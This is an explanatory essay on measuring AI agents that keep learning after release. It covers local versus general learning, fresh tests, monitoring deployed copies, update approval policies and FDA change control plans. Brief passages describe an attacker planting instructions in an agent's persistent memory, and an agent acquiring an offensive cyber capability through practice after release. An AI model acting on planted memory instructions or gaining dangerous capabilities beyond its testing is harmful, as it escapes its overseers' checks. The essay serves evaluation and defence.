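Weak skills have more room to improve than strong ones. If practice closes half the distance to the maximum score of 100 in every skill, scores of 70, 60, 40 and 30 become 85, 80, 70 and 65. The range, which is the best score minus the worst, falls from 40 to 20. This would happen even if all the learning were general, so a narrower range isn't suspicious in itself.

Feedback also tends to concentrate on weak skills. Users usually correct an agent when it makes a mistake, and many learning methods rewrite the agent's notes after failed tasks. With equal numbers of tasks, a skill that fails 70% of the time produces more than twice as many corrections as one that fails 30% of the time.

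What the system stores in response may be too specific. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, tested five methods that repeatedly rewrite a skill file after practice, and a sixth in which the model writes the file once. They ran each method on six benchmarks with the same model, then froze the 36 files and tested them on hidden tasks of the same kind. Of these files, 21 improved performance on the training tasks. Five of the 21 kept the whole gain on the hidden tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none.

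The files that carried over badly often turned the solution to one task into a rule for every task. One file specified particular column names and an output file as if every spreadsheet task needed them. In another case, an edit changed an instruction to create a summary file when a task required one into an instruction to always create one. It raised the training score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5. An earlier edit in the same run, which added general checks of the output, raised the test score by 10 points but the training score by only 2.5, so the harmful edit looked better on training scores alone.

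The counts may overstate how much of the learning was local. The test sets had between 17 and 40 tasks, so one task could move a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points. Selecting the files with training gains also favours those that were lucky in training, and their gains would tend to shrink on new tasks even if the learning wasn't local. The over-broad rules are more direct evidence, though Piao and colleagues give them as examples and didn't count how often they occurred.

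Finally, evaluators often re-test the system on the tasks it practised, because those tasks are already available. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that researchers mostly evaluate agents with memory within a single benchmark or type of task. In such a test, learning answers that work only on those tasks raises the score as much as general improvement does.

### One assistant and two reports

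Suppose a travel company uses an assistant to serve one airline's passengers for three months. The company then tests a frozen copy of the assistant on new cases from that airline and from an airline the assistant has never dealt with. The numbers are invented, and we assume the assistant started with the same scores for both airlines.

| Skill | Start | Familiar test | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|
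| Answering questions | 70 | 80 | 72 |
| Booking flights | 60 | 78 | 62 |
| Processing refunds | 40 | 76 | 41 |
| Rerouting after cancellations | 30 | 74 | 30 |
| Average | 50 | 77 | 51.25 |
| Range | 40 | 6 | 42 |

The assistant has stored the airline's refund codes and a list of connections to offer when particular flights are cancelled. The list works well for new passengers because the same few flights keep getting cancelled, but it is useless at another airline.

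A report based on the familiar test would show average success rising from 50% to 77%, with no skill below 74%. A reader would reasonably conclude that the assistant was no longer weak at rerouting. If the company then moved the assistant to the second airline, it would expect about 26 failures in every 100 reroutings but get about 70.

The fresh test would instead mislead the first airline. The assistant now handles 44 more of every 100 reroutings correctly than a new copy would, but its average gain is only 1.25 points. From that average, the airline might conclude that three months of use taught the assistant almost nothing, and ask for a replacement. Both reports are accurate, and each is useful for a different decision.

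The difference between the familiar and fresh tests is clearer when scores are compared with a pass mark, such as the median person's score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, and one possible profile it describes is a system that beats the median person on all ten. If the median travel agent scored 70 on each skill here, the assistant would beat that person on all four skills in the familiar test but only one in the fresh test.

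The framework also recommends reporting the uncertainty of each score, which strongly affects the range. With 100 tasks per skill, each familiar score has a standard error of about 4 points. Four skills with the same true success rate of 77% would therefore have an average range of almost 9 points by chance alone. The measured range of 6 is consistent with no difference between the skills, and the change from 40 to 42 on the fresh test is far too small to distinguish from chance.

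### Chollet's argument about bought skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) set out the general problem before today's agents existed. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and we can infer something about that ability from their skill. The inference fails for a machine because its developers can give it the same skill by building in knowledge of the game or supplying enough training data.

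Chollet illustrates this with a program that uses a lookup table of situations, each stored with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and repeats its action. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well. But its ability to handle unfamiliar situations depends only on its rule for judging similarity, and adding situations to the table doesn't change that rule.

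An agent that retrieves its most similar past case works somewhat like this table, except that a language model can adapt the case instead of only repeating it. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on games without instructions count strongly against Chollet's 2019 view that deep-learning systems in general resemble such tables. Whether or not that view is right, a high score on a practised task can come from general ability or from a large amount of relevant experience, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

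Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, accounting for the difficulty and variety of the tasks. By this definition, the amount of practice behind each score matters as well as the score, so a fresh test isn't enough on its own. An assistant that started at 30% with every new airline but reached 74% after a few cases would be a very efficient learner, and testing a frozen copy would not reveal this.

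Critics have questioned the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzles, because it relies on the ARC benchmarks. These are good reasons not to treat one efficiency score as a measure of general intelligence, but they don't weaken the narrower point about practised skills, which is all the travel company needs.

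### Strengths that hide weaknesses

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes another way a system can look more capable than it is. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten areas worth 10% each, based on a long-established theory of human mental abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% in total but 0% on storing new long-term memories.

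"A Definition of AGI" uses the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses its strengths to make up for serious weaknesses, and warns that these workarounds can create "a brittle illusion of general capability". One example is a very long context window. A model that can't store anything permanently can still appear to remember a project if someone includes the whole project in its context each time. Another is a search tool, which can hide a model's unreliable recall of facts and its lack of a memory for its own experiences.

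This claim differs from the one about practice because neither workaround requires the system to learn anything from use. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say that practice makes profiles look even. An evaluator can find a workaround by taking away the tool or shortening the context, but has to change the environment to find local learning. A workaround and local learning can also occur together, as when an agent fills a long context with one airline's rules.

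Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions or using similar but distinct ones, in case a company has trained its model on the test. This would catch a memorised answer but not the travel assistant, whose list of connections works for any passenger on the same cancelled flight. They also recommend publishing the profile along with the total, but this helps only if the profile comes from suitable tests, because the assistant's familiar profile hides its weakness as much as the average does.

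Replying in *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) welcomes the use of several areas but objects to weighting them equally. A system that scored 90% on speed and 0% on long-term storage would still earn 9 points for speed, even though it couldn't retain anything and this would affect nearly all its work. Reynolds agrees about the workarounds, saying that current models use long contexts and retrieval to "fake persistence".

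Workarounds have some merit, however, and people use them too. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D in a midterm and then works twice as hard. We wouldn't call that student's later good grade an illusion. A person who keeps a diary to make up for a poor memory may also be reliable at work. A workaround is brittle if it fails when conditions change, for example when a project outgrows the context window. Evaluators can test for that without deciding whether the system has the "real" ability.

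### When the practised score is the right one

Chollet accepts that skill at a task is the right measure if that task is all the system has to do. This is true for an airline that uses the assistant permanently, and for the firm with only one client's invoices to process.

The argument extends to a company with many clients if the assistant adapts easily and reliably to each one. Suppose its success rate at rerouting rises steadily from 30% to 74% over the first 50 cases with every new airline, then stays there. Its average success rate is about 73% over a contract with 1,000 cases, but only about 39% over a contract with 20. The familiar profile therefore predicts performance well over the long contract but very poorly over the short one.

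The consequences of mistakes also matter. The assistant would fail about 24 times in those first 50 cases, compared with 13 if it had started at 74%. Eleven extra failures per client may be acceptable when a person checks each new itinerary before the passenger sees it. They would be harder to accept in an emergency service, where early cases matter as much as later ones.

There is a strong argument that scores without adaptation are also misleading. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 language models before and after giving them the same preparation. They distinguish training on the test task, such as practising multiple-choice questions, from training on the test's actual questions, which is cheating. Compared with older models trained with the same amount of computing, models trained after November 2023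 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The researchers then trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for the exam and about 600,000 examples for the mathematics test. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test. Older models gained much more, and many rose above the level of random guessing. Their original scores had been low mostly because they lacked preparation.

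A further experiment suggests that the older models had lacked practice with multiple-choice questions. On two other benchmarks, newer and older models performed about equally when the test measured which answer each model rated most likely. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Knowledge of the subject can't explain that change. After both groups received the same training on multiple-choice questions, the lead shrank to about 1 point.

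Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban such training, and athletes everywhere eventually adopted it. The researchers likewise propose preparing every model equally, since nobody can reliably detect or prevent training for a test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how far two benchmarks agree about which models are better with Kendall's τ, which is

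τ = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order.

The average Kendall rank correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after models had equal preparation. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks on average agreed on the order of 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. A model that looked unusually good at one kind of task had often just prepared more for it.

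Rankings can become more consistent across skills while each model's profile stays uneven. Suppose three models score 80, 60 and 40 on one skill and 40, 30 and 20 on another. The models rank in the same order on both skills, but each scores twice as high on the first. Equal preparation can therefore correct a comparison between models without showing whether any one of them is equally capable across tasks. Zhang and colleagues also accept that testing a model without added preparation remains useful for judging whether it is ready to deploy.

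Equal preparation isn't completely neutral either, because someone has to choose the training material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the material. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model practises on that question, then answers each of the benchmark's other questions many times and is rewarded when an answer matches its most common one.

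This preparation almost closed a 27-point average gap between a mathematics model and versions of it that developers had trained further. Wang and Heckel infer that the original model could already reason roughly as well as most of the further-trained versions. Some versions that had learned from a stronger model kept their lead, so the method doesn't erase every difference.

To check for memorisation, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores on both halves were nearly the same. This is a familiar test in the sense used earlier, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would hold on a different kind of mathematics problem. Their interpretation is plausible because a model is unlikely to learn much mathematics from its own majority votes. It would be less plausible for the travel assistant, because the list of connections is new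 information. A large gain from practice can mean that the system used an ability it already had or that it acquired something local, and only a fresh test can show which.

### Learning that does carry over

Some learning from use is clearly general, at least within a type of work. In the study by Piao and colleagues, every skill file raised the agent's score on a set of clinicians' health questions, even though the questions came from medical specialties the agent hadn't practised. It scored 23.9% without a skill file and between 28.6% and 32.4% with the existing methods.

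*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports larger gains. An agent built its memory from failures on 16 tasks, and the memory then raised its success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points. The agent applied the stored lessons to orders, customers and policies that hadn't appeared in the original tasks. It improved only where the new tasks still produced the kind of failure the lessons addressed. This is why EvoAgentBench links each test task to a training task that needs the same procedure.

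*EvoMemBench* (2026) suggests why results vary between types of work. Memories carried over more consistently between environments where agents use software tools than between parts of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Different tools often require the same sequence of decisions, such as checking an intermediate result before choosing the next step. The parts of ALFWorld have less in common, and memories from one sometimes made the agent perform worse in another. Singh and colleagues similarly found partial transfer when their game-playing agents faced stronger opponents.

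The trading experiments by Lin and colleagues include both kinds of test. One set of held-out tasks varies the market's prices and settings. The other also changes how the agent sees the market or which opponents it faces. The table shows the gain over an agent that never learns, in the benchmark's own units. It also shows how much the stored skill contributed, according to the switch-off check described earlier.

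| Method | Gain, similar markets | Gain, shifted markets | Contribution of the stored skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | +1.24 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 | +0.45 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 | +0.01 |
| SkillX | +0.25 | −0.09 | +0.09 |

SkillBoost and Trace2Skill kept about a third of their gains in the shifted markets, while SkillOpt and SkillGrad did worse there than an agent that had learned nothing. Lin and colleagues interpret the losses as overfitting, meaning that the methods adjusted too closely to their practice tasks. The smaller differences may be due to chance.

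The last column gives only one figure for all the held-out tests. SkillGrad's two gains average 0.09, so a skill file that helped in similar markets and hurt performance in shifted ones could show almost no contribution overall. Reporting the contribution separately for each kind of market would show whether that happened.

### Finding out which case applies

An evaluator who sees a profile become more even can run four further tests. The table shows the results to expect from the travel assistant in two cases: if it has stored only local answers, or if it has become better at the work in general.

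| Test | Mostly local answers | Mostly general improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Compare familiar and fresh profiles | Even on the familiar test, uneven on the fresh one | Weak skills rise on both |
| Switch off the memory | Familiar scores fall, fresh scores stay low | Scores fall on both |
| Change a rule and supply the new one | The assistant keeps using the old refund code | It uses the new code at once |
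| Let it learn at a new airline | Weak skills need as much practice as before | Weak skills start higher or need less practice |

**Comparing the profiles.** The evaluator needs starting scores for both airlines, and these should come from different tasks than the ones used to identify the weak skills. A skill can look weak because of bad luck on the first test, and its score will then tend to rise on the next one without any learning.

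Switching off a system's memory shows whether the improvement is stored there, but not whether it is general. Useful general lessons in a notes file disappear along with the local ones, so the evaluator has to run the test in both environments. If the scores don't fall in either, the improvement probably came from something else, such as a new version of the model. A system that has changed its weights has no memory file to switch off, so the evaluator would test a checkpoint from before the practice instead.

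The evaluator also needs to know how much the scores vary without memory. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li and colleagues included agents that forgot everything between playthroughs. From the early playthroughs to the late ones, the average score of such an agent rose by 0.3 points with Kimi K3 but fell by 5.1 points with Claude Opus 5. A change of 5 points in that benchmark is therefore weak evidence of learning or forgetting.

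A test that changes a rule must let the assistant find the new one, or it will measure guessing. Suppose the airline changes its refund code and updates the manual that the assistant can read. An assistant that still enters the old code is relying on a stored answer when it should check the manual. If it uses the new code immediately, it can replace an outdated fact, though it may be unable to handle a different airline's whole refund process. If its performance drops but quickly recovers, that would mean the stored answer was specific to the old rule but easy to replace.

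**Learning at a new airline.** The assistant keeps learning during this test, unlike in the fresh test, and the evaluator records how many cases it needs to reach a chosen level, such as 70%, in each skill. The invented figures below show two possible results at the second airline.

| Skill | First airline | Second airline, outcome A | Second airline, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
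| Booking flights | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Processing refunds | 30 | 32 | 5 |
| Rerouting after cancellations | 45 | 47 | 6 |

In outcome A, the assistant has to learn almost everything again. Its scores eventually become even at each airline, but the amount of practice it needs remains uneven, with none for answering questions and 47 cases for rerouting. In outcome B, it has learned how to find out an airline's rules and needs only six cases to become competent at rerouting. The frozen copy could score 30 on rerouting in both outcomes, so the fresh test alone would not measure the most important thing the assistant learned in outcome B.

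The case for practised scores depends on outcome B. To establish it, the evaluator should test the assistant at several new airlines, because the second one may happen to resemble the first. Requiring a score of 70% at two checkpoints in a row is also better, so that one lucky result doesn't count as competence. A skill that never meets this standard should still appear in the table, for example as "more than 300 cases". The evaluator should also record the number of corrections from users, since their time may cost more than the computing.

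These tests can also show that an assistant has learned a general method for refunds but only a list of connections for rerouting. Evaluators should therefore report results for each skill rather than label the whole system as local or general.

Piao and colleagues tried a check that took fewer resources, in which a language model read the finished skill files and scored how general they were. Its scores ranked 108 of 126 pairs of files in the same order as the test results. The model was much worse at predicting the effect of single edits, and judged both edits described earlier harmful. Reading the files can help an evaluator decide what to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

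The same study suggests a way to design systems with this problem in mind. The researchers' own method keeps only a general guide to writing skills, and writes a new skill for each task from the files and tools at hand. It discards details such as column names when the task ends. This method had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. It could also check its work and retry once, which the other methods couldn't, so the lead doesn't come only from avoiding stored details.

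### The missing experiment

Each part of the explanation has evidence behind it, but there seems to be no direct evidence that practice makes a whole profile look falsely even. Piao and colleagues trained a separate skill file for each type of task, so they didn't track whether one system's strong and weak skills converged. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that less prepared models catch up with better prepared ones, but they compared different models rather than the skills of one model.

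The workflow experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer, because it followed a weak and a strong skill in the same agent. The weaker skill was handling requests with missing information. Meta-Harness narrowed the gap between the two skills by 13.5 points, ReasoningBank left it unchanged, and GEPA widened it by 4 points, which may be due to chance. So practice doesn't always even out a profile, even when the tests are of the same kind as the practice. The study didn't test the agent in a new environment, so we can't tell whether the narrower gap would have lasted there.

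A direct experiment could use the two airlines in both roles. One copy of the assistant practises at airline A and another at airline B, and the evaluator tests both copies at both airlines. For each skill, the local part of the learning is

local part = [(A's copy at A − A's copy at B) + (B's copy at B − B's copy at A)] / 2.

Suppose the cases at airline B are harder, which lowers every score there by 10 points. On rerouting, A's copy scores 74 at A and 20 at B, a difference of 54. B's copy scores 64 at B and 30 at A, a difference of 34. Averaging the two differences cancels the effect of difficulty and gives 44 points, the advantage of having practised at the airline where a copy is tested.

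With four skills and 100 tasks per score, the evaluator would need 800 attempts before practice and 1,600 afterwards. Many of the groups that already run these benchmarks could run that many, although testing several copies at each airline would give a more reliable result. The evaluator could also give some copies the same number of corrections for every skill and let others receive corrections only when they fail. If only the second group's familiar profile became even, the likely cause would be that those copies received more corrections on their weak skills than on their strong ones.

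## Re-assessing a system that keeps changing after release

The company tested only one system before release, but copies of the travel assistant that practise at different airlines develop different profiles. With 1,000 customers, the company soon has 1,000 profiles that keep changing. A full description of the product is then a distribution that gives, for each skill and date, the share of copies at each level of performance.

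An average can hide the most important part of this distribution. Suppose every copy handles 80% of refunds correctly at release. Three months later, 950 copies still do, but 50 have learned a bad rule and handle only 40% correctly. The average is now 78%, a drop an evaluator could easily attribute to chance. The company should therefore also report the average of the worst 5% of copies, which has fallen from 80% to 40%.

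### What the pre-release test still covers

The pre-release test measures the state in which every new copy starts, so its results remain accurate for a new customer's first day. They also remain accurate for anything that use can't change. If the control code refuses payments above €500 and the agent can't edit that code, the limit still holds after a year of learning. A limit that exists only as a written instruction needs re-testing, because later notes may contradict it.

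Ding and colleagues explain that when an agent resets after every task, a designer can argue for safety one task at a time, on the grounds that the agent behaves well if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. This argument fails for an agent that stores state between tasks. An attacker can plant an instruction in the agent's memory during one session, and the agent may act on it weeks later, when the prompt contains nothing suspicious. The agent can also take a procedure that once worked and repeat it where it no longer fits.

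A company can extend the pre-release test by letting copies of the system learn first. It might put 20 copies through three simulated months with different customers, then test them and report the range of results. This would show how much the system tends to change, though real customers may teach it things that the simulated ones didn't.

### Dangerous capabilities that appear after release

In its July report on EBR-bench, Epoch AI argued that learning on the job would make it harder to determine before release whether a system has dangerous capabilities, since it could acquire them afterwards. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and the model always fails at the third step. If the model can't learn, this result is also evidence of how it will perform next month. If it can learn, one copy may find a way past the third step after weeks of attempts. Its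 user could then give the resulting skill file to other copies, which wouldn't need the practice.

The same report found no visible learning, so at the time the argument mostly concerned future systems. By October, leading models had begun to improve at the game with practice, which made the argument more pressing. This does not show that deployed agents have learned anything dangerous. A player can replay a board game easily and see the result each time, while many harmful projects are slow, expensive and hard to repeat.

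Arguably, a user who can correct the third step must already know how to do it, so the agent adds little. This is a good objection for abilities that an expert has to teach, but a much weaker one for abilities that an agent can acquire by trial and error, such as finding faults in software, where a program can check each attempt within seconds.

Testers can partly address the problem by giving the model long practice and expert advice before release. If the model succeeds only with that help, the laboratory knows what knowledge it was missing and can watch for signs that it has gained that knowledge after release.

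### A monitoring procedure

The company needs to save a checkpoint at release, after every update that reaches all customers, and at regular intervals for a sample of copies. Each checkpoint should include the model version, the harness, the permissions and the accumulated state.

It should choose most of this sample at random. If a share p of all copies has a fault, the chance that a random sample of n copies includes at least one of them is

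1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty copy, the company needs a random sample of 59 copies if 5% have the fault, or 299 if 1% do. It should also check copies with unusually long use, large memories or broad permissions separately, because a random sample may contain few of them.

Each sampled copy then takes two tests. The *fixed set* has the same tasks every time, and the *renewed set* has new tasks and environments each time. A new copy also takes both tests, as a no-memory control. The invented scores below show the reasons for this design.

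| | At release | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, used copies | 80 | 84 |
| Fixed set, new copy | 80 | 85 |
| Renewed set, used copies | 79 | 70 |
| Renewed set, new copy | 79 | 76 |

The used copies improved by 4 points on the fixed set, but the new copy improved by 5. The vendor has probably updated the model, and three months of learning added nothing on these tasks. On the renewed set, the new copy's score fell by 3 points despite the better model, so the new tasks are probably harder. The used copies scored 6 points below the new copy, which suggests that their notes hurt their performance in unfamiliar settings.

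The company should decide in advance which events will trigger a full re-test, meaning the whole pre-release assessment on several saved checkpoints. Reasonable triggers include:

- a change to the weights, or to prompts, skills or code that all copies share
- a new tool or a broader permission
- a confirmed fall in any skill beyond a set limit
- success by any copy on a test of dangerous capabilities
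- a serious complaint from a user
- six months without a full test

Finally, the company needs an earlier state it can restore if a copy becomes faulty. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in their survey of 435 works on persistent agents. Restoring old files doesn't recall an email or cancel a half-finished purchase. It also erases useful lessons and may bring back a password or permission the customer has since withdrawn, so the company has to apply those withdrawals again. Restoring only the code, as MOSS does, may not help, because a harmful memory would survive. Companies should rehearse the procedure on a test copy before they need it.

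### Privacy and cost

A checkpoint of a customer's agent may contain names, prices and passwords. The company can protect this data by running the tests on the customer's computers and collecting only the scores. It should also remove credentials from the checkpoint and connect it to simulated tools. Otherwise, a test of how the agent handles refunds might issue a real refund.

Saved checkpoints conflict with a customer's right to delete. Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in material that the agent derived from it. It can also survive in an old checkpoint. The company can set an expiry date for checkpoints and delete the record from all of them, but an earlier expiry date limits how far back it can return. Customers may also refuse to take part, and those with the most sensitive work are probably the most likely to do so. The company should therefore publish the refusal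 rate and test with simulated customers of that kind.

Testing 60 copies on four skills with 50 tasks each and eight attempts per task would take 96,000 attempts. A monthly check can be much smaller if the company spreads its attempts over many copies. Suppose it tests m copies with n attempts each, on tasks drawn at random from a large pool. The standard error of the average score is

√(σ_c² / m + σ_a² / (m × n)),

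where σ_c is the standard deviation between copies and σ_a is the standard deviation of a single attempt. Let these be 10 and 45 points. With 2,400 attempts in total, 60 copies with 40 attempts each give a standard error of 1.6 points, while 12 copies with 200 attempts each give 3.0.

However, 40 attempts measure any one copy only roughly, with a standard error of about 7 points. The company can test many copies briefly every month and then test the suspicious ones in depth.

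### Twenty checks and a false alarm

Suppose the company checks 20 skills each month, and each check has a 5% chance of reporting a fall when nothing has changed. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The company would therefore see a false alarm in most months. A full re-test each time would waste a lot of money, and staff might soon ignore the alarms. Checks that share the same copies aren't fully independent, so the actual figure would differ from 64%, but false alarms would still be a problem.

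A simple correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by 20, to 0.25% per check. The chance of any false alarm then drops to just under 5%, but the company misses more real losses. With 400 attempts per score and a success rate of 80%, a measured fall has to reach about 8 points, instead of 4.7, to raise an alarm. The chance of detecting a real fall of 6 points drops from about two thirds to about a quarter.

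Repeating the test is often better. The company keeps the 5% false-alarm rate for each test but acts only if a second test, with new attempts at both checkpoints, also shows a fall. Together, the two tests give a false alarm 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, the same rate as before, and detect the 6-point fall about 46% of the time. The company pays for the second test only when the first one raises an alarm.

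### Ten small losses

A system can also lose a lot of performance through updates that each pass the company's check. Suppose the company accepts an update if the score falls by no more than one point from the previous version. Ten updates that each lose one point would all pass, and a score of 90 would fall to 80.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) used simulated medical software to study this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They call it "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. Researchers in those trials often show only that a new drug isn't worse than an existing one by more than a fixed margin. If they compare each new drug with the last one approved, the standard can slip every time.

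The simulated software classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its *sensitivity* is the share of ill patients it classifies as ill, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 5 points and at least one rises. In the first simulation, each proposed update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next. Every update is acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two consecutive updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. After ten approved updates, both are 6.25 points lower.

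Comparing each update with the last approved version consistently led to bio-creep in this simulation. Comparing each update with the original version sets a lower limit on performance, but it doesn't protect later improvements. If the software's score has risen from 70 to 90, an update that lowers it to 71 still beats the original. In a second simulation, where the proposed versions improved for 15 periods and then alternately got worse and better, comparing updates with the original did little better than approving all of them.

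Feng and colleagues therefore require each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Apart from testing errors, no measure can then fall more than one margin below its earlier peak. Their main policy also limits testing errors to a budget of 0.2 expected bad approvals in any window of 15 periods. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. A budget that had to last forever would eventually leave too little for any update to pass. A second policy, suited to a company that can tolerate an occasional drop, returns some of the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

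These protections make good updates harder to approve. In the second simulation, the simple comparison with the last version had the best average performance because its less strict tests let more good updates through. Confirming that a system has stayed within a small margin also takes many attempts. A company would need almost 20,000 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of confirming that an unchanged system with a score of 80% has lost no more than one point.

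Feng and colleagues also assume that the patients and the source of data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval policies that work when these change. Agents are harder still because thousands of copies may each rewrite their notes several times a day, and no company can approve every edit this way. A company can apply an approval policy to updates that all customers receive, and compare each sampled copy's score with both its release score and its best confirmed score.

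### Using the same held-out tasks again

A fixed set of tasks gradually becomes less reliable even if nobody sees the tasks, because the scores give information about the correct answers. For example, a developer who knows nothing about the subject could submit 100 sheets of random answers to a test of 100 yes-or-no questions and learn only each sheet's total score. If the developer then reversed every answer on the sheets that scored below 50 and chose the majority answer to each question, the combined sheet would score about 79 on average, but the developer would still average 50 on new questions.

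Few developers would do this on purpose, but many keep the edits that raise a test score and drop those that lower it, which has a similar effect over many rounds.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to use one held-out set many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the held-out tasks:

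1. The developer submits a version, and the algorithm calculates its average score on the practice tasks and on the held-out tasks.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the practice average. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out average with some noise added, and subtracts one from a budget B.
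4. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within a distance τ of the score that the version would have on the whole population of tasks. This holds as long as fewer than B of the m submissions are overfitted, meaning that their practice average is more than τ/2 away from that true score. The number of held-out tasks must be at least of the order of

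(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))).

Because of the logarithm, a developer can submit a huge number of versions if few are overfitted. The limit on overfitted versions is much tighter, since it grows only as about the square of the number of tasks. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), a related proposal, contrasts its method with this limit.

The guarantee is of little direct use for ordinary test sizes. With 100 submissions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% risk of error, the theorem's constants require about 55 million held-out tasks. A standard statistical bound gives the same accuracy with about 1,660 new tasks for each submission, or 166,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over the tightest possible ones, so Thresholdout may work well with far fewer tasks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

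Agents also break several of the assumptions. The tasks have to be independent samples from one unchanging population, but customers' work changes over time. The developer must have no other access to the held-out tasks, but an agent may come across them in a log or on the web. Each task's score must depend only on that task and the version under test, which isn't true if a copy remembers one test task while doing the next. Freezing the copy and resetting it between tasks solves this last problem.

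An assistant that has practised at one airline will often score much higher there than on held-out tasks from other airlines. The gap will then exceed the threshold on almost every check, and each of those checks uses up part of the budget, so Thresholdout will soon stop returning results. The practice and held-out tasks need to come from the same population for the budget to last.

A company can still use a simpler algorithm from the same paper, SparseValidate, which reports only whether a version passed or failed and stops after a set number of failures. With 20 checks and at most two failures, at most 211 different sequences of answers are possible. If any version chosen without looking at the results had a one-in-a-million chance of a misleading answer, choosing versions in response to earlier answers could raise that chance to at most 211 in a million, or about 1 in 5,000. So the evaluator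 can withhold the detailed scores on the fixed set, tell the developers only "pass" or "fail", and replace the set after the second failure.

### Planned changes to medical software in the United States

Regulators also have to decide which changes need a new assessment. In the United States, a company that sells medical software generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the company to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the planned changes without another submission.

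The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts. The first lists the specific changes. The second sets out how the company will develop, test and install them, including the criteria each change must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks. A plan can cover changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically, the latter of which the FDA calls "continuous learning". According to Healthcare Dive, the company should also specify whether all devices will change in the same way or differently depending on the clinical site, so the FDA allows copies of a device to differ.

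If an update fails the plan's criteria, the company can't install it under the plan and will probably need a new review. If the company departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

The law also contains a partial safeguard against bio-creep. Many companies get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the company must compare its own device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. However, if the FDA clears the changed version in a later submission, other companies can compare their devices with it. Whether a product gets worse under its own plan depends on the plan's criteria, so a company that compares each update only with the previous one could still have the problem Feng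 and colleagues describe.

Section 515C is in force as of December 2026. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), isn't binding. It recommends the same three parts.

The FDA describes continuous learning as changes to the AI model, which fits new weights better than new notes saved by an agent. But the legal test for whether a change needs a new review concerns its effect on safety and effectiveness. If a medical agent stored a lesson that altered how it read scans, this could plausibly count as a change to the device even though its weights stayed the same. A note about one patient's appointment presumably would not. A company can't list in advance every note an agent will write, but it could perhaps specify the kinds of notes and the test each must pass before the agent uses it.

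### Systems that continue to learn in the European Union

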